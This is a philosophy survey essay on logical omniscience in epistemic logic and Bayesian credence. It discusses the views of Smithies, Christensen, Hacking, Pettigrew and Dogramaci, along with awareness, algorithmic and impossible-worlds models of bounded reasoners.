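Smithies designed the account to explain why an ideal agent is certain of every logical truth, and it would do so if it were true. But a critic who doubts that an ideal agent must have this certainty has little independent reason to accept that an unproved theorem can justify belief in itself.

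### What kind of idealization omniscience is

Defenders of the standard models often say that logical omniscience is an idealization. In "The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I" (1991), Robert Stalnaker asked what kind of idealization it could be. The answer affects what we can conclude from the fact that real people are not logically omniscient.

Logical omniscience might be a simplification of the kind scientists often use. Smithies's example is a model in ecology that treats the size of an animal population as a continuous quantity, though it is always a whole number. The model is strictly false, but harmlessly so. Yap (2014), in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, compares omniscient agents to the frictionless planes of physics, which suit the study of some things and not others. This seems right for Zoe. If we want to know what she learns from her hen's clucking, it does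 not matter that we also model her as knowing every tautology.

Stalnaker pointed out a limit to this defence. An agent that already knows every consequence of its beliefs has no use for deductive reasoning, so a theory that assumes omniscience leaves out the activity we want to understand when we study how people reason.

Some simplifications can be reversed by later adding what was left out, as physicists add friction to a model of a frictionless plane. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, distinguishes these from "degenerate" idealizations, which cannot be reversed this way. Omniscience in a Kripke model looks degenerate, because no change to the accessibility relation removes it.

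Another answer is that the models ignore how hard it can be for agents to get at the information they have. Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) writes that standard Bayesianism, which combines the probability axioms with a rule for learning from evidence, assumes that everything is instantly accessible. He would like a more realistic model, but is not sure that a simple, systematic one exists.

Smithies's own answer is that omniscience is an ideal in the sense of a standard for how agents ought to think. Only this answer supports the claim that the mathematician's credence fell short of rationality. If omniscience is merely a useful simplification, like a frictionless slope in physics, then lacking it is not a failure.

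### Finite agents

A natural objection is that no finite agent could meet this standard. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, develops the objection by asking how much logic an agent needs to have beliefs at all. He gives the example of a story in which Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. Watson throws a smoke bomb into the room and shouts "fire", and the opponent runs to the hiding place. Holmes could predict this because he knew what she wanted and believed, and expected her to act accordingly.

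Such predictions would fail if believers did not have to reason at all. Suppose a man wants to live, and believes that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that he is standing below the dam and will drown if it breaks. If he never draws even the most useful conclusions from his beliefs, we have no reason to expect him to run, or to do anything else in particular.

But we can't require complete logical ability either. Any set of beliefs has infinitely many consequences, and most of them are too long for anyone to state in a lifetime. Even a creature that had the resources of the whole galaxy until the end of the universe couldn't state most of them. Cherniak calls this limitation the finitary predicament.

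Requiring only the inferences that seem useful to the agent is still too demanding. Many mathematicians want to know whether Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes) follows from the axioms they accept. None has been able to find out, but we do not deny that they believe the axioms. An agent that could always make such inferences would find most of mathematics trivial. Cherniak adds that a human who tried to meet the standard would be irrational, because humans have more urgent things to do, such as staying alive.

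He concludes that a believer must make some, but not all, of the sound inferences that seem useful, and must remove some, but not all, inconsistencies. Which ones we can expect depends on psychology. Easy inferences count for more than hard ones, and failing to combine two beliefs is worse when the agent has both in mind. For example, someone who is thinking both that trumpet practice will anger the landlord and that they are practising right now should infer that they will anger the landlord.

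This minimum is compatible with full coherence as an ideal, because an agent can have beliefs without being ideally rational. Cherniak challenges the ideal more directly when he argues that people should make all and only the useful inferences that are feasible for them. The mathematician in 1980 fully met that standard.

### Evaluation without blame

This challenge relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. Smithies replies that the principle is true for blame but not for evaluation. It would be unfair to blame a juggler who cannot keep the balls in the air, but jugglers still ought to keep them there. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife. They may be unable to give up the belief, and we don't blame them for it, but we still call the belief irrational.

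Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, argues that many of our ordinary standards apply even if nothing can fully meet them. Perhaps no human being could be completely free of wishful thinking or prejudice, but it is better to have less of both. No car can be perfectly efficient, but engineers can still compare cars by how close they come. Christensen made the same point in his earlier book, where he wrote that "we need not grade on effort".

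This reply seems to answer the argument from human limits well. It also weakens Dogramaci's complaint that probabilism counts good reasoners as irrational, since someone can fall short of an ideal and still reason as well as anyone could. But it does not show that logical omniscience is the right ideal. Knowing every ordinary fact is also an unattainable ideal, so defenders of the view still need to answer Foley.

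The ideal should also have some bearing on what people do, but Smithies explains why it is bad advice to tell them to move their credences as close to the ideal ones as they can. Suppose someone gives me a list of 50 theorems and 50 logical falsehoods, all so complicated that I can only guess which are which. The ideal credences are 1 for each theorem and 0 for each falsehood. I could try to approximate them by giving credence 0.9 to the sentences I guess to be theorems and 0.1 to the rest. If half of my guesses are right, my total squared error is 41. If I give every sentence a credence of 0.5, it is only 25.

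According to Smithies, the quality of an agent's reasoning should approach the ideal. By ordinary standards, an agent should take the option that ranks highest by the ideal standard among those it can reach by good enough reasoning. He compares this to a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally the player would shake the winner's hand, but if he is so angry that he might hit the winner, he should leave the court.

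### Reasons to doubt one's own logic

Christensen himself came to see a different problem, which would remain even if people could make themselves coherent. Suppose I prove a complicated theorem T and check the proof several times. I have made mistakes in simpler sums, so it seems reasonable not to be certain. I should not bet my house against a nickel that the proof is right. If the house is worth $200,000, the bet is worth taking only if my credence is above about 0.99999975. But T is a logical truth, so coherence requires my credence in T to be exactly 1.

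Let M be the claim that my belief in T is false and results from a mistake in my thinking. If M is true, T is false. A coherent agent that gives M any credence above 0 must therefore give not-T at least as much, and so must give T less than 1. I may be able to make myself certain of T, but doing so would apparently make me less rational.

Christensen uses a stronger case to test the reply that the proof of T also proves that M is false, and so leaves nothing to doubt. After I finish the proof, a trusted colleague tells me that my friend Jocko has been putting a drug in people's coffee, and I have just had coffee with him. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of those who take it, and most of them notice only sweaty palms. My palms are sweaty. It would be absurd to dismiss this news because I have a proof, even if I am in the unaffected 1% and the proof is correct.

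The same problem arises for an agent that never makes logical mistakes. It does not know every fact about the world, and it may not know that it is reliable. A perfect record so far would not rule out a mistake today. The agent also could not establish its reliability by proving 10,000 theorems and noting that it believes only true ones. Christensen compares this to testing a fuel gauge against its own reading.

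He concludes that three attractive ideals conflict:

1. An agent's credences should respect logic by being coherent.
2. Its beliefs about ordinary facts, including facts about its own reliability, should fit its evidence.
3. Its confidence in a conclusion should reflect how reliable it thinks the reasoning was.

An agent with evidence that its reasoning may be faulty can't satisfy every ideal of rationality. If it is certain of a logical truth, it ignores the risk of error, and if it is not certain, it is incoherent. Christensen still counts coherence as an ideal. Scientists want theories that are simple and fit the data, and a conflict between these aims does not make either worthless. More coherence is better if other things are equal, but here the agent can be fully coherent only by ignoring evidence that its reasoning may be faulty.

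Smithies agrees that ordinary people should lose confidence in T when they hear about the coffee, but denies that the ideals conflict. In his view, I still have justification for being certain of T after hearing the news, but I can't use it, because I would have reacted in much the same way to a faulty proof. An ideal agent does not have this weakness, so it can be certain of T even if it concludes that its reasoning was probably bad.

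Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, considers it irrational to think "my proof is probably flawed, but T is certainly true", because an agent who thinks this has to credit itself with remarkable luck. Skipper also holds that if a person has a justification for a belief, they must be able in principle to use it. A baseball fan who believes out of wishful thinking that his team will win may have good evidence for the belief and could rely on it, whereas the news about the coffee prevents an ordinary reasoner from relying on the proof. Smithies could reply that a better reasoner with the same evidence could still use the justification, so whether it is usable "in principle" depends on how much better at reasoning we may imagine the person to be.

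Skipper concludes that ideal rationality does not require logical omniscience, while Christensen keeps coherence as one ideal among several. Christensen's position seems easier to defend than Smithies's, because it does not require an agent to be certain of a conclusion while doubting the reasoning behind it. But it creates a problem for probability theory. In the standard theory, an agent that learns evidence E replaces its credence in T with P(T and E) / P(E). If T is a logical truth, a coherent agent starts with P(T) = 1, so P(T and E) equals P(E), and the new credence in T is also 1. As Christensen notes, no evidence about the coffee can lower it, so the standard rule cannot be used to work out how confident the drugged logician should be in T.

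## The view that coherence is relative to what the agent can rule out

The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to establish the standard theory of credence, also described one of the simplest cases against it. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he imagined a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox.

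*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012) takes up Savage's question and weakens two of the three axioms. It was first published in 1967, directly after Savage's paper in the same journal. An agent must be certain of a logical truth only if it knows that the claim is a logical truth. It must add up its credences in two claims that exclude each other only if it knows that they do. A sure loss is then a loss in every case the agent has not ruled out, rather than in every case that logic allows.

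Consider the googolth digit of pi again, with ten tickets, one on each digit from 0 to 9. An agent that has not computed the digit but sees that exactly one ticket must be right cannot rule out any of the ten cases. The table compares two sets of credences this agent might have.

| Credence in each digit | Cost of all ten tickets | Payout | Squared error, whichever digit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
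| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.900 |
| 0.114 | 1.14 | 1 | 0.886² + 9 × 0.114² ≈ 0.902 |

An agent with credences of 0.114 loses 0.14 in each of the ten cases, and its credences are slightly less accurate in each case than credences of 0.1. The agent can discover both facts without computing anything about pi, so its credences are at fault. Credences of 0.1 have neither defect. Only one of the ten cases is mathematically possible, but an agent that can't tell which one can't use this fact.

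### Worlds the agent has not ruled out

Richard Pettigrew has developed Hacking's proposal into a fuller theory and applied it to the accuracy argument as well. He objects that counting only the ways things could really have been would mean judging agents from a better informed position than their own. Roughly, he takes rationality to be doing as well as one can with limited resources, judged from one's own limited perspective.

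Pettigrew concludes that we should judge coherence by the personally possible worlds, meaning the ways things could be that the agent has not yet ruled out, even if logic rules them out. For someone who has not followed a proof that there are infinitely many primes, these may include worlds where the axioms of arithmetic are true but there are only finitely many primes. Experience, testimony and reasoning can all rule out worlds. Seeing a goat rules out worlds with no goat there, and completing a truth table for a tautology rules out worlds where it is false. Pettigrew takes no view on what an impossible world is made of. The theory requires only that every claim to which the agent gives a credence is either true or false in each world.

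The resulting norm, personal probabilism, requires that some spread of weights over the personally possible worlds match the agent's credences. Two theorems support this norm. De Finetti's theorem implies that an agent is open to a loss in every personally possible world exactly when no such spread exists. A later theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues gives the same condition for accuracy dominance. Ordinary probabilism is the special case for agents who have ruled out exactly what logic rules out.

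The demands of coherence grow as an agent learns. For example, let A be "the digit is 3" and B be "the digit is 7", and let C be a formula that means "A or B", though the agent has not yet worked this out.

1. At first the agent sees no connection between the three claims. All eight combinations of true and false are personally possible, and any three credences are allowed, including 0.1 in A, 0.1 in B and 0.02 in C.
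2. The agent deciphers C. This rules out the four combinations in which C fails to match "A or B". The credence in C must now be at least as high as the credence in A and the credence in B, and no higher than their sum. With 0.1 in A and in B, that means between 0.1 and 0.2.
3. The agent notices that the digit can't be both 3 and 7. One more combination goes, and the credence in C must now be exactly 0.2.

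The same applies to the credences of 0.114. If the ten claims about pi were in a notation the agent could not read, so that it did not see that exactly one was right, the ten prices would be the same and the agent would have done nothing wrong.

### How an agent learns a logical fact

Suppose the agent with credence 0.1 in each digit proves that the digit is odd. It already had credence 0.5 in that claim, so it can treat the proof like any other evidence. Using the standard rule, conditionalization, it sets its credence in each even digit to 0 and divides its credence in each odd digit by 0.5, which gives 0.2.

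The step from 0.114 to something better is less familiar. What the agent learns when it sees that exactly one of the ten claims is true may not be a claim it had considered before, so it may have no earlier credence to divide by. Pettigrew's answer is that the agent should be able to describe its old credences as a spread of weights over its old worlds, and then apply the usual rule to the weights. For the ten claims, one such spread works as follows:

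1. Each of the ten worlds where exactly one claim is true gets a weight of 0.086, which makes 0.86 in all.
2. The other 0.14 goes in equal shares to the worlds where exactly two claims are true. Each claim is true in a fifth of these worlds and gets 0.028 from them. Together with 0.086 this gives 0.114, the old credence.
3. On learning that exactly one claim is true, the agent discards the second group and divides each 0.086 by 0.86. The new credence in each digit is 0.1.

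Pettigrew calls this superconditioning, and shows that an agent whose plan for learning fits no such spread can be made to lose money by bets placed before and after it learns. But the rule gives less guidance than conditionalization, because many spreads can fit the same credences. The agent could instead have put 0.1 of the doubtful weight on "0 and 1 are both right" and 0.04 on "2 and 3 are both right". It would then end up with about 0.016 in 0 and 0.133 in 9. Its old credences give no reason to prefer the first spread to this one, so an agent with ten equal credences may have very unequal ones after a purely logical discovery.

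### Old evidence and limited reasoning

Hacking's idea also bears on Clark Glymour's 1980 argument that the standard theory can't explain how evidence scientists already have supports a new theory. Astronomers knew well before Einstein's theory of gravity that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Their credence in the shift was already 1, so conditionalizing on it would change nothing. Yet the shift seemed to strongly support Einstein's theory.

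Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that the new evidence was a logical fact, that the theory implies the shift. A logically omniscient agent would have known this as soon as it understood the theory, so the proposal works only for agents that can be unsure what follows from what. Let H be the theory and L the claim that H implies the shift, and suppose a scientist gives these weights to the four combinations:

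| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The scientist's credence in H starts at 0.4. Proving L leaves only the first column, and the credence rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

Pettigrew uses this case to argue that ruling out worlds directly can't be the only way to learn logic. If the scientist had credences only in H and in the shift, learning L would only remove the world where H is true and the shift does not occur. That world already has weight 0, because the scientist is certain of the shift, so the credence in H would not rise. The scientist therefore needs a separate credence in L.

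The weights in the table favour Garber's conclusion, though. If 0.3 and 0.1 were swapped, learning L would lower the credence in H from 0.4 to about 0.33, and personal probabilism permits that too. Garber's proposal therefore shows how a proof could confirm a theory, but not that it must. Richard Jeffrey, who had always found this the "really troubling" one of Glymour's objections, extended Garber's treatment with help from John Etchemendy, David Lewis and Calvin Normore.

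For Haim Gaifman (2004), credences have to respect only the logical connections that an agent with limited deductive resources can establish within a limited stock of sentences. The stock can include the ten claims about the digit and the short argument that exactly one is true, but leave out the long computation that picks out the digit. Credences of 0.1 are then coherent and credences of 0.114 are not, as on Hacking's account. It is difficult to say where the limit lies. Bjerring and Skipper objected in 2020 that Hacking's account does not capture what people with limited resources can and cannot infer. Pettigrew prefers not to fix any length of proof or any restricted language, and instead to take into account the effort that reasoning requires.

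Savage's problem cannot be solved without impossible worlds merely by letting an agent have no opinion on some mathematical claims. De Finetti's definition of coherence does allow this, since it applies only to bets the agent has priced, and Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane have applied it to the digits of pi. But even one priced bet can make the agent incoherent. Suppose the agent has priced a single ticket, on "the digit is 7", at 0.10. If the possible cases are those that mathematics allows, there is only one, and in that case the ticket is worth either 0 or 1. If it is worth 0, buying it at 0.10 is a sure loss, and if it is worth 1, selling it at that price is a sure loss. The agent can be coherent only if more cases count as possible.

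### When logical ignorance is a fault

An obvious worry about Hacking's view is that it rewards laziness. Someone who never reasons about logic never rules out a world by reasoning, and so faces fewer demands. Hacking's reply, which Pettigrew develops, uses a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good showed that an agent who updates by conditionalization never expects to do worse by getting free information before a decision, and expects to do better if the information might change the decision. If getting the information takes time, effort or money, the agent should get it whenever the expected gain outweighs them.

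This gives a partial answer to Savage. Suppose a quiz pays $100 for naming the right digit. For an agent with credence 0.1 in each digit, a guess is worth $10. After the computation the agent would be sure of winning $100, so the computation is worth up to $90. If it costs more, the agent should guess, and it is not irrational to leave the digit uncomputed. A similar theorem covers accuracy. The computation reduces the expected squared error of the ten credences from 0.9 to 0, but to decide whether that justifies spending an afternoon on it, the agent needs some way to weigh accuracy against time.

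The account seems to match ordinary judgement in many cases. Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p), then p", is a tautology, but few people see this at once. A student who has just learned truth tables can reasonably doubt it before filling in the four rows, but not afterwards. A logic teacher can check it with far less effort, and so has less excuse for not having done so.

Pettigrew also uses Good's theorem to explain why a being with no limits on its thinking should know all of logic but need not know every ordinary fact. Such a being can reason without effort, but counting the stars might still take a lot of effort. This reply to Foley does not need Smithies's claim that logical truths justify belief in themselves. However, it distinguishes logic from ordinary facts by the effort needed to learn them, so a being that could count the stars without effort would be equally obliged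 to count them.

This only partly solves Savage's problem. Good's theorem includes the effort of finding the digit, but an agent also has to work out what finding it would be worth. That was easy for the quiz, but for a long proof with uncertain uses it may be harder than the proof itself. If the agent first has to decide whether the estimate is worth making, the same problem arises again. Pettigrew's theory specifies which reasoning an agent ought to do, but a limited agent cannot always follow it as a procedure.

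### Agents who rule out almost nothing

The main objection to this approach is that if the agent's own possibilities set the standard, an agent that rules out almost nothing can never violate it. Dogramaci raises this objection against a view similar to Hacking's, held by the philosopher Robbie Williams. Williams wanted to allow reasonable doubt even about simple logical laws. Some philosophers respond to paradoxes such as "this sentence is false" by denying that "P or not-P" is always true, and Williams thinks one can sensibly be undecided about whether they are right. He therefore measures coherence against the agent's doxastic possibilities, which are roughly the worlds that the agent's beliefs don't rule out.

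Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.5 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to snow, but only 0.75 to "rain or snow". This looks like a violation if the person thinks it can't do both, but Dogramaci says the credences themselves are good evidence that the person thinks it might. A student in a logic class who understands a proof and accepts its premises, but still doubts the conclusion, can likewise say that for her the conclusion might be false. Every apparent violation becomes a reason to credit the agent with one more possibility, which removes the violation. The argument assumes that it is never right to call someone irrational when another description has no disadvantage. Dogramaci finds this premise very plausible but admits he has no argument for it.

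Williams replied that an agent's possibilities might depend on which logic it accepts, regardless of what it says on a given day. Someone who accepts classical logic would then have no possibilities that break its laws. But the original problem returns, because anyone who accepts classical logic and is confident of the axioms of arithmetic would again have to be confident of Fermat's last theorem. Williams must therefore choose between a norm that nobody can violate and one that demands too much.

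Pettigrew takes the objection to apply to personal probabilism as well, and replies that it confuses two claims. It may be true that for any logical truth, somebody could rationally doubt it. It does not follow that somebody could rationally doubt every logical truth, or that any particular person may rationally doubt the ones they have proved. Pettigrew has derived the law "if (if p then q), then (if not-q then not-p)" many times while teaching logic, so he has ruled out every world where it is false, and rationality requires him to be certain of it. He could still fail to be certain, because ruling out worlds and adjusting credences are separate processes. Reasoning normally does both, but on a bad day he might rule out those worlds and still have a credence of 0.5 in the law.

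The reply is logically correct, but it does not address the main part of the objection, which is about how to describe the teacher on the bad day. Dogramaci could say that if the teacher now doubts the law, the worlds where it is false are open to him again. Pettigrew needs worlds that have been ruled out to stay ruled out despite present doubts, so he defines personal possibility by what the agent's reasoning and experience have excluded, not by what the agent believes. This definition also lets him avoid the choice Williams faced, because accepting classical logic excludes nothing about Fermat's theorem until somebody goes through a proof.

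Christensen's logician proved a theorem correctly and then heard that her coffee was probably drugged. If her proof ruled out every world where the theorem is false, personal probabilism requires her to have credence 1 in the theorem. The news about the coffee can't lower that credence, because in this theory learning only ever removes worlds. Pettigrew could deny that the proof ruled those worlds out, but he leaves open what exactly counts as ruling out a world. One account he suggests requires a reliable process, and the logician, who is among the 1% the drug doesn't affect, did use one.

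The remaining case is the agent who has never reasoned. Such an agent does not violate personal probabilism, so Pettigrew's answer has to come from Good's theorem. Suppose a ticket on Peirce's law costs $50 and pays $100, and filling in the truth table takes effort worth $1. Two students have not filled it in.

| Credence in Peirce's law | Expected value without the table | Expected value with it, before the cost | Should the student do the table? |
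|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0 | 0.5 × $50 = $25 | Yes |
| 0.001 | $0 | 0.001 × $50 = $0.05 | No |

The first student can be criticized for not doing the truth table. The second, who dismissed a tautology without looking at it, can't be, because the expected gain depends on her own credences and she is almost sure that she would learn nothing new from the table. The accuracy version gives the same result. Even a being that can reason without using any resources escapes criticism if it starts out certain that the law is false, since by Good's theorem it then expects no gain from checking. So Pettigrew can explain what is wrong with lazy agents who are in doubt, but not with those who are sure. He might answer that probabilism is just as tolerant of people who are sure, without evidence, how a coin has landed. That is fair, but the student could check the tautology by reasoning through a four-row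 truth table, while nobody can find out how a coin landed just by thinking.

### Norms on reasoning over time

Dogramaci prefers to build on Hacking's original version, with two changes. The first replaces what the agent knows with what it is in a position to know, so that people can't avoid a requirement by refusing to believe the obvious. The second requires an agent to draw a conclusion only if it is considering the matter, or ought to be. This change comes from Gilbert Harman, who argued in 1986 that good thinkers avoid filling their minds with useless conclusions, such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". Kelly should still conclude that she is in danger from the bear, because her own safety ought to interest her. Since a thinker can leave a question alone, Dogramaci rejects the comparison between an ideal thinker and an ideal chess player, who must make some move.

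He also argues that the basic norms of rationality govern reasoning as well as its results. Probabilism specifies how an agent's credences should fit together at a given time, but not how the agent should arrive at them. A person could satisfy it through a bizarre train of thought and still have reasoned badly. Under one norm he proposes, an agent that is considering a set of claims, and is in a position to know that exactly one of them is true, must use that knowledge to revise its credences in them until they add up to 1. His example is a detective who knows that either the butler or the maid committed the murder, but not both.

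Credences of 0.114 in each of the ten digits violate this norm even if the agent never notices that only one digit can be right, provided that it is considering the claims and could easily see the connection. The student who dismissed Peirce's law also violates it, if a four-row table is enough to put her in a position to know the answer. Here Dogramaci's norms have an advantage over Pettigrew's. They may also do better with the drugged logician. Once she hears about the coffee, she is plausibly no longer in a position to know her theorem, so she is no longer required to be certain of it. Before that, however, the norms require her to have a credence of 1 in anything she is considering and can know, which is hard to reconcile with her sensible refusal to bet her house against a nickel.

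Dogramaci's own argument that easy steps lead to omniscience also does not seem to apply to these norms. A mathematician who cares about Goldbach's conjecture need not care about each line of a proof that nobody has found, so the norms do not require her to take the easy step to each of those lines.

This view depends heavily on what it means to be in a position to know something. Dogramaci grants that the notion has no obvious analysis, and assumes that people can know what follows by a simple step but not a remote consequence whose proof they lack. Cases in between are hard. For example, a patient person could compute the hundredth digit of pi, given a suitable formula and enough time, but it is unclear whether this person is already in a position to know it. The phrase "could find" in the test for fault drawn from Pierre's case had the same ambiguity. Pettigrew's account does better on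 this point because it depends only on whether the digit is worth the time it would take to compute.

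## The view that limited or divided minds need a different model of belief

Hacking, Pettigrew and Dogramaci describe an agent by a single set of credences and disagree about how to judge it. Other philosophers and logicians think the model of belief needs to change. Many logicians respond to the omniscience of agents such as Zoe in Kripke models by adding a further condition for knowledge, or by letting logic fail in some worlds. Robert Stalnaker and his followers keep the ordinary worlds but allow one person to have several separate states of belief.

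### Awareness, topics and algorithms

People can hardly believe a claim that has never crossed their minds. In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern built a model on this idea. An agent's implicit beliefs are whatever is true in every world it considers possible, so they are closed under logic. Its explicit beliefs are those implicit beliefs that it is also aware of. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give the matching condition for knowledge. An agent in world *w* explicitly knows a sentence φ if and only if:

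1. φ is true in every world the agent considers possible, and
2. φ belongs to A(*w*), the set of sentences the agent is aware of in *w*.

Let S be a remote consequence of "there is a hen in the yard". Suppose Zoe is aware of "there is a hen in the yard" and of "if there is a hen in the yard, then S", but not of S by itself. All three are true in every world she considers possible, but she explicitly knows only the first two, so her explicit knowledge is not closed under known implication.

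The model does not explain why Zoe is aware of some sentences and not others, because whoever builds it chooses the set. Economists usually choose it by vocabulary, so that an agent is unaware of exactly the sentences that mention something it has never thought of. Halpern and Pucella's example is someone weighing the consequences of an attack on Iraq who cannot conceive of some of the outcomes. This method works well for things an agent has never thought of, but not for things it has failed to work out. If Zoe has thought about hens and dogs, she is aware of every sentence about them, so she again knows every tautology about them, however long. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, report that Ellery Eells made a similar objection to Garber's treatment of old evidence in 1985, namely that even a very small language contains logical truths too complex for us to insist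 on certainty about them.

Francesco Berto and others have developed topic-sensitive models, which have a similar strength and weakness. In these models, a claim's content consists of its topic and the worlds where it is true, and an agent can believe the claim only if it grasps the topic. "There is a hen in the yard" entails "there is a hen in the yard or the googolth digit of pi is odd", yet Zoe can believe the first without the second if she has never heard of pi. But words such as "not" and "or" add no topic, so topics alone do not explain how she could fail to believe a long tautology about hens. In 2020 Peter Hawke, Aybüke Özgün and Berto combined topics with the idea of a divided mind.

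If we know how an agent reasons, we can put its method into the model. In the algorithmic approach, an agent has a procedure that takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "?", and the agent knows the sentence if and only if the result is "yes". Halpern and Pucella apply this to an eavesdropper that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983. The eavesdropper can split joined messages and can decrypt a message if it has the key, but it cannot break the encryption any other way. If it intercepts an encrypted message and a greeting with the key attached, it splits off the key and reads the message. Without the key, it learns nothing about the contents, even if unlimited computation would reveal them. The approach is less helpful when nobody knows which method the eavesdropper uses. In that case, Halpern and Pucella suggest a model that records only whether the eavesdropper has managed to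 read the message, and an awareness model can do this.

### Impossible worlds

None of this seems quite right for someone like Alice, who wonders whether a large number is prime. She understands the question and has no particular algorithm in mind. She considers it possible that the number is prime and possible that it is not, but only one of these is mathematically possible.

Hintikka and Veikko Rantala dealt with such cases by adding impossible worlds, in which logical laws may fail. An agent still knows a sentence if and only if it is true in every world the agent considers possible, but some of those worlds may now be impossible. In an ordinary world, the truth of a complex sentence depends on the truth of its parts. For an impossible world, the modeller lists which sentences are true, and all others are not.

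Suppose Zoe considers one impossible world besides her two ordinary ones. Its list contains "there is a hen in the yard" and "if there is a hen in the yard, then S", but not S. The first two sentences are true in all three worlds, while S is true in only two, so Zoe knows both premises but not the conclusion.

Kripke had used a milder device in 1965, when he modelled some weak logics of possibility and necessity with "non-normal" worlds, where everything is possible and nothing is necessary. "And", "or" and "not" still work normally in those worlds, so Zoe could not doubt a long tautology in a model that used them.

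It is often hard to say which impossible worlds an agent has in mind. If Alice understands multiplication, for example, it is unclear how she could picture a world where a composite number has no factors. Halpern and Pucella answer that people describe worlds only loosely and discard those that fail some simple test. If Alice is interested in *k* numbers, she starts with 2^*k* worlds, one for each way of sorting the numbers into prime and composite, and leaves the details of multiplication unspecified. Using her test, she may be able to tell that 3 is prime, but not whether 2^24,036,583 − 1 is. She discards more worlds as she calculates, much as Pettigrew's agents do.

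Loose description can also explain how someone comes to hold inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a college has one rule that female students may play sports and another that female teachers may not. An administrator who imagines the cases by applying each rule separately will include one where a woman is both a student and a teacher. Under the rules, she both may and may not play, but the administrator may never have looked at the case closely enough to notice the contradiction.

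### What adding probability changes

For any finite list of sentences, each of these approaches can represent an agent that knows exactly the sentences on the list. Halpern and Pucella explain how to build the models. In the algorithmic model, the procedure answers "yes" to the listed sentences and to nothing else. In the impossible-worlds model, the agent considers only one world, an impossible one where exactly those sentences are true. In the awareness model, the agent considers no worlds, so every sentence is vacuously true in all the worlds it considers, and it knows exactly the sentences it is aware of, which are those on the list.

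The equivalence is less impressive than it sounds, because in each case the modeller has written down the answer by hand. It also breaks down when an agent must consider at least one world. An awareness model then needs an ordinary world where everything the agent knows is true, so the agent can't know both X and not-X. An impossible-worlds model can still allow this if all the worlds the agent considers are impossible. (If we require knowledge to be true, as it is in the everyday sense, awareness and impossible worlds become equivalent again.)

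This difference matters for credences because a model must distribute a total weight of 1 over worlds. An awareness model gives all of it to ordinary worlds. Awareness affects what the agent knows about its credences but not the credences themselves, so logically equivalent claims always get the same credence, and the credences in X and not-X always add up to 1. With impossible worlds, the only remaining rule is that each credence lies between 0 and 1. The following weights produce the credences of the agent who bet on the coin under the cup.

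| Which sentences are true in the world | Weight |
|---|---|
| X only | 0.4 |
| not-X only | 0.3 |
| both X and not-X | 0.3 |

X has a credence of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and not-X has 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The weights add up to 1 as usual, and the only unusual feature is how sentences are assigned truth or falsity.

A model with impossible worlds can therefore represent reasonable doubt about the googolth digit of pi, which an awareness model can't. It can represent the credences of 0.7 and 0.6 just as easily, and it has no standard by which they are mistaken.

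### Keeping some logical competence

A good model should allow for ignorance of hard theorems while still treating people as able to reason. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give the example of someone who is more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, a mistake that anyone who understands "and" should avoid.

Dogramaci's argument about easy steps also applies to the obvious remedy, which is to require that credences never fall across an easy step. If credences never fall at any step of a proof, they can't be lower at its last line than at its first.

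Restricting the impossible worlds does not help either. If they had to obey a logic weaker than the classical one, agents would know every truth of that logic, and nobody does. If they only had to contain the trivial consequences of whatever is true in them, they would still contain every consequence that a series of trivial steps can reach. When such a series leads from A to B, a world where A is true and B is not must violate the requirement at some step.

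Skipper and Bjerring therefore put no restrictions on impossible worlds, and represent an agent's competence by the inferences it can make. They give the agent a set of inference rules and a maximum number of steps, *n*. Reasoning replaces each impossible world with one whose list may also include sentences the agent can infer from the old list within *n* steps. The weights stay the same.

Suppose a world with weight 0.7 lists "it is raining", "if it is raining, the match is off" and "if the match is off, the pub is empty". For simplicity, suppose also that none of these sentences is true in the remaining worlds and that the agent draws the obvious conclusions.

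| Steps taken | Credence in "it is raining" | Credence in "the match is off" | Credence in "the pub is empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An agent that can take only one step can reach the second row but not the third. More generally, Skipper and Bjerring prove that if B follows from A in *n* steps and the agent has credence *x* in A, then some *n*-step reasoning gives it a credence of at least *x* in B. It can also become certain of any tautology it can prove in *n* steps. With *n* = 0 the agent can't reason at all. Given a complete set of rules, it can carry out any proof if *n* is large enough.

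These results concern what an agent could come to believe. Berto and Mark Jago object that a theory of rationality should specify what the agent ought to believe, and in this model doing nothing always counts as a permitted piece of reasoning. Skipper and Bjerring reply, like Harman, that nobody should draw every conclusion they can. They add that choosing which conclusions to draw falls outside the theory, just as choosing which evidence to collect does. That seems reasonable, but it also means that the model gives no grounds for criticizing an agent with credences of 0.7 and 0.6 that could easily see the problem but leaves it alone. Criticizing that agent would require adding something like Dogramaci's norms on reasoning.

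Another drawback of the model is that reasoning can raise an agent's credence in an ordinary claim but never lower it. This follows from the definitions, because reasoning only adds sentences to the lists and the weights never change. Suppose an agent gives credence 0.5 to a complicated contradiction and then proves it false. The agent can become certain of its negation, but will still have a credence of 0.5 in the contradiction. Real reasoners often lose confidence in a claim when they think it through, so the model needs some way to discard worlds as well as extend them.

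### Doubts about words

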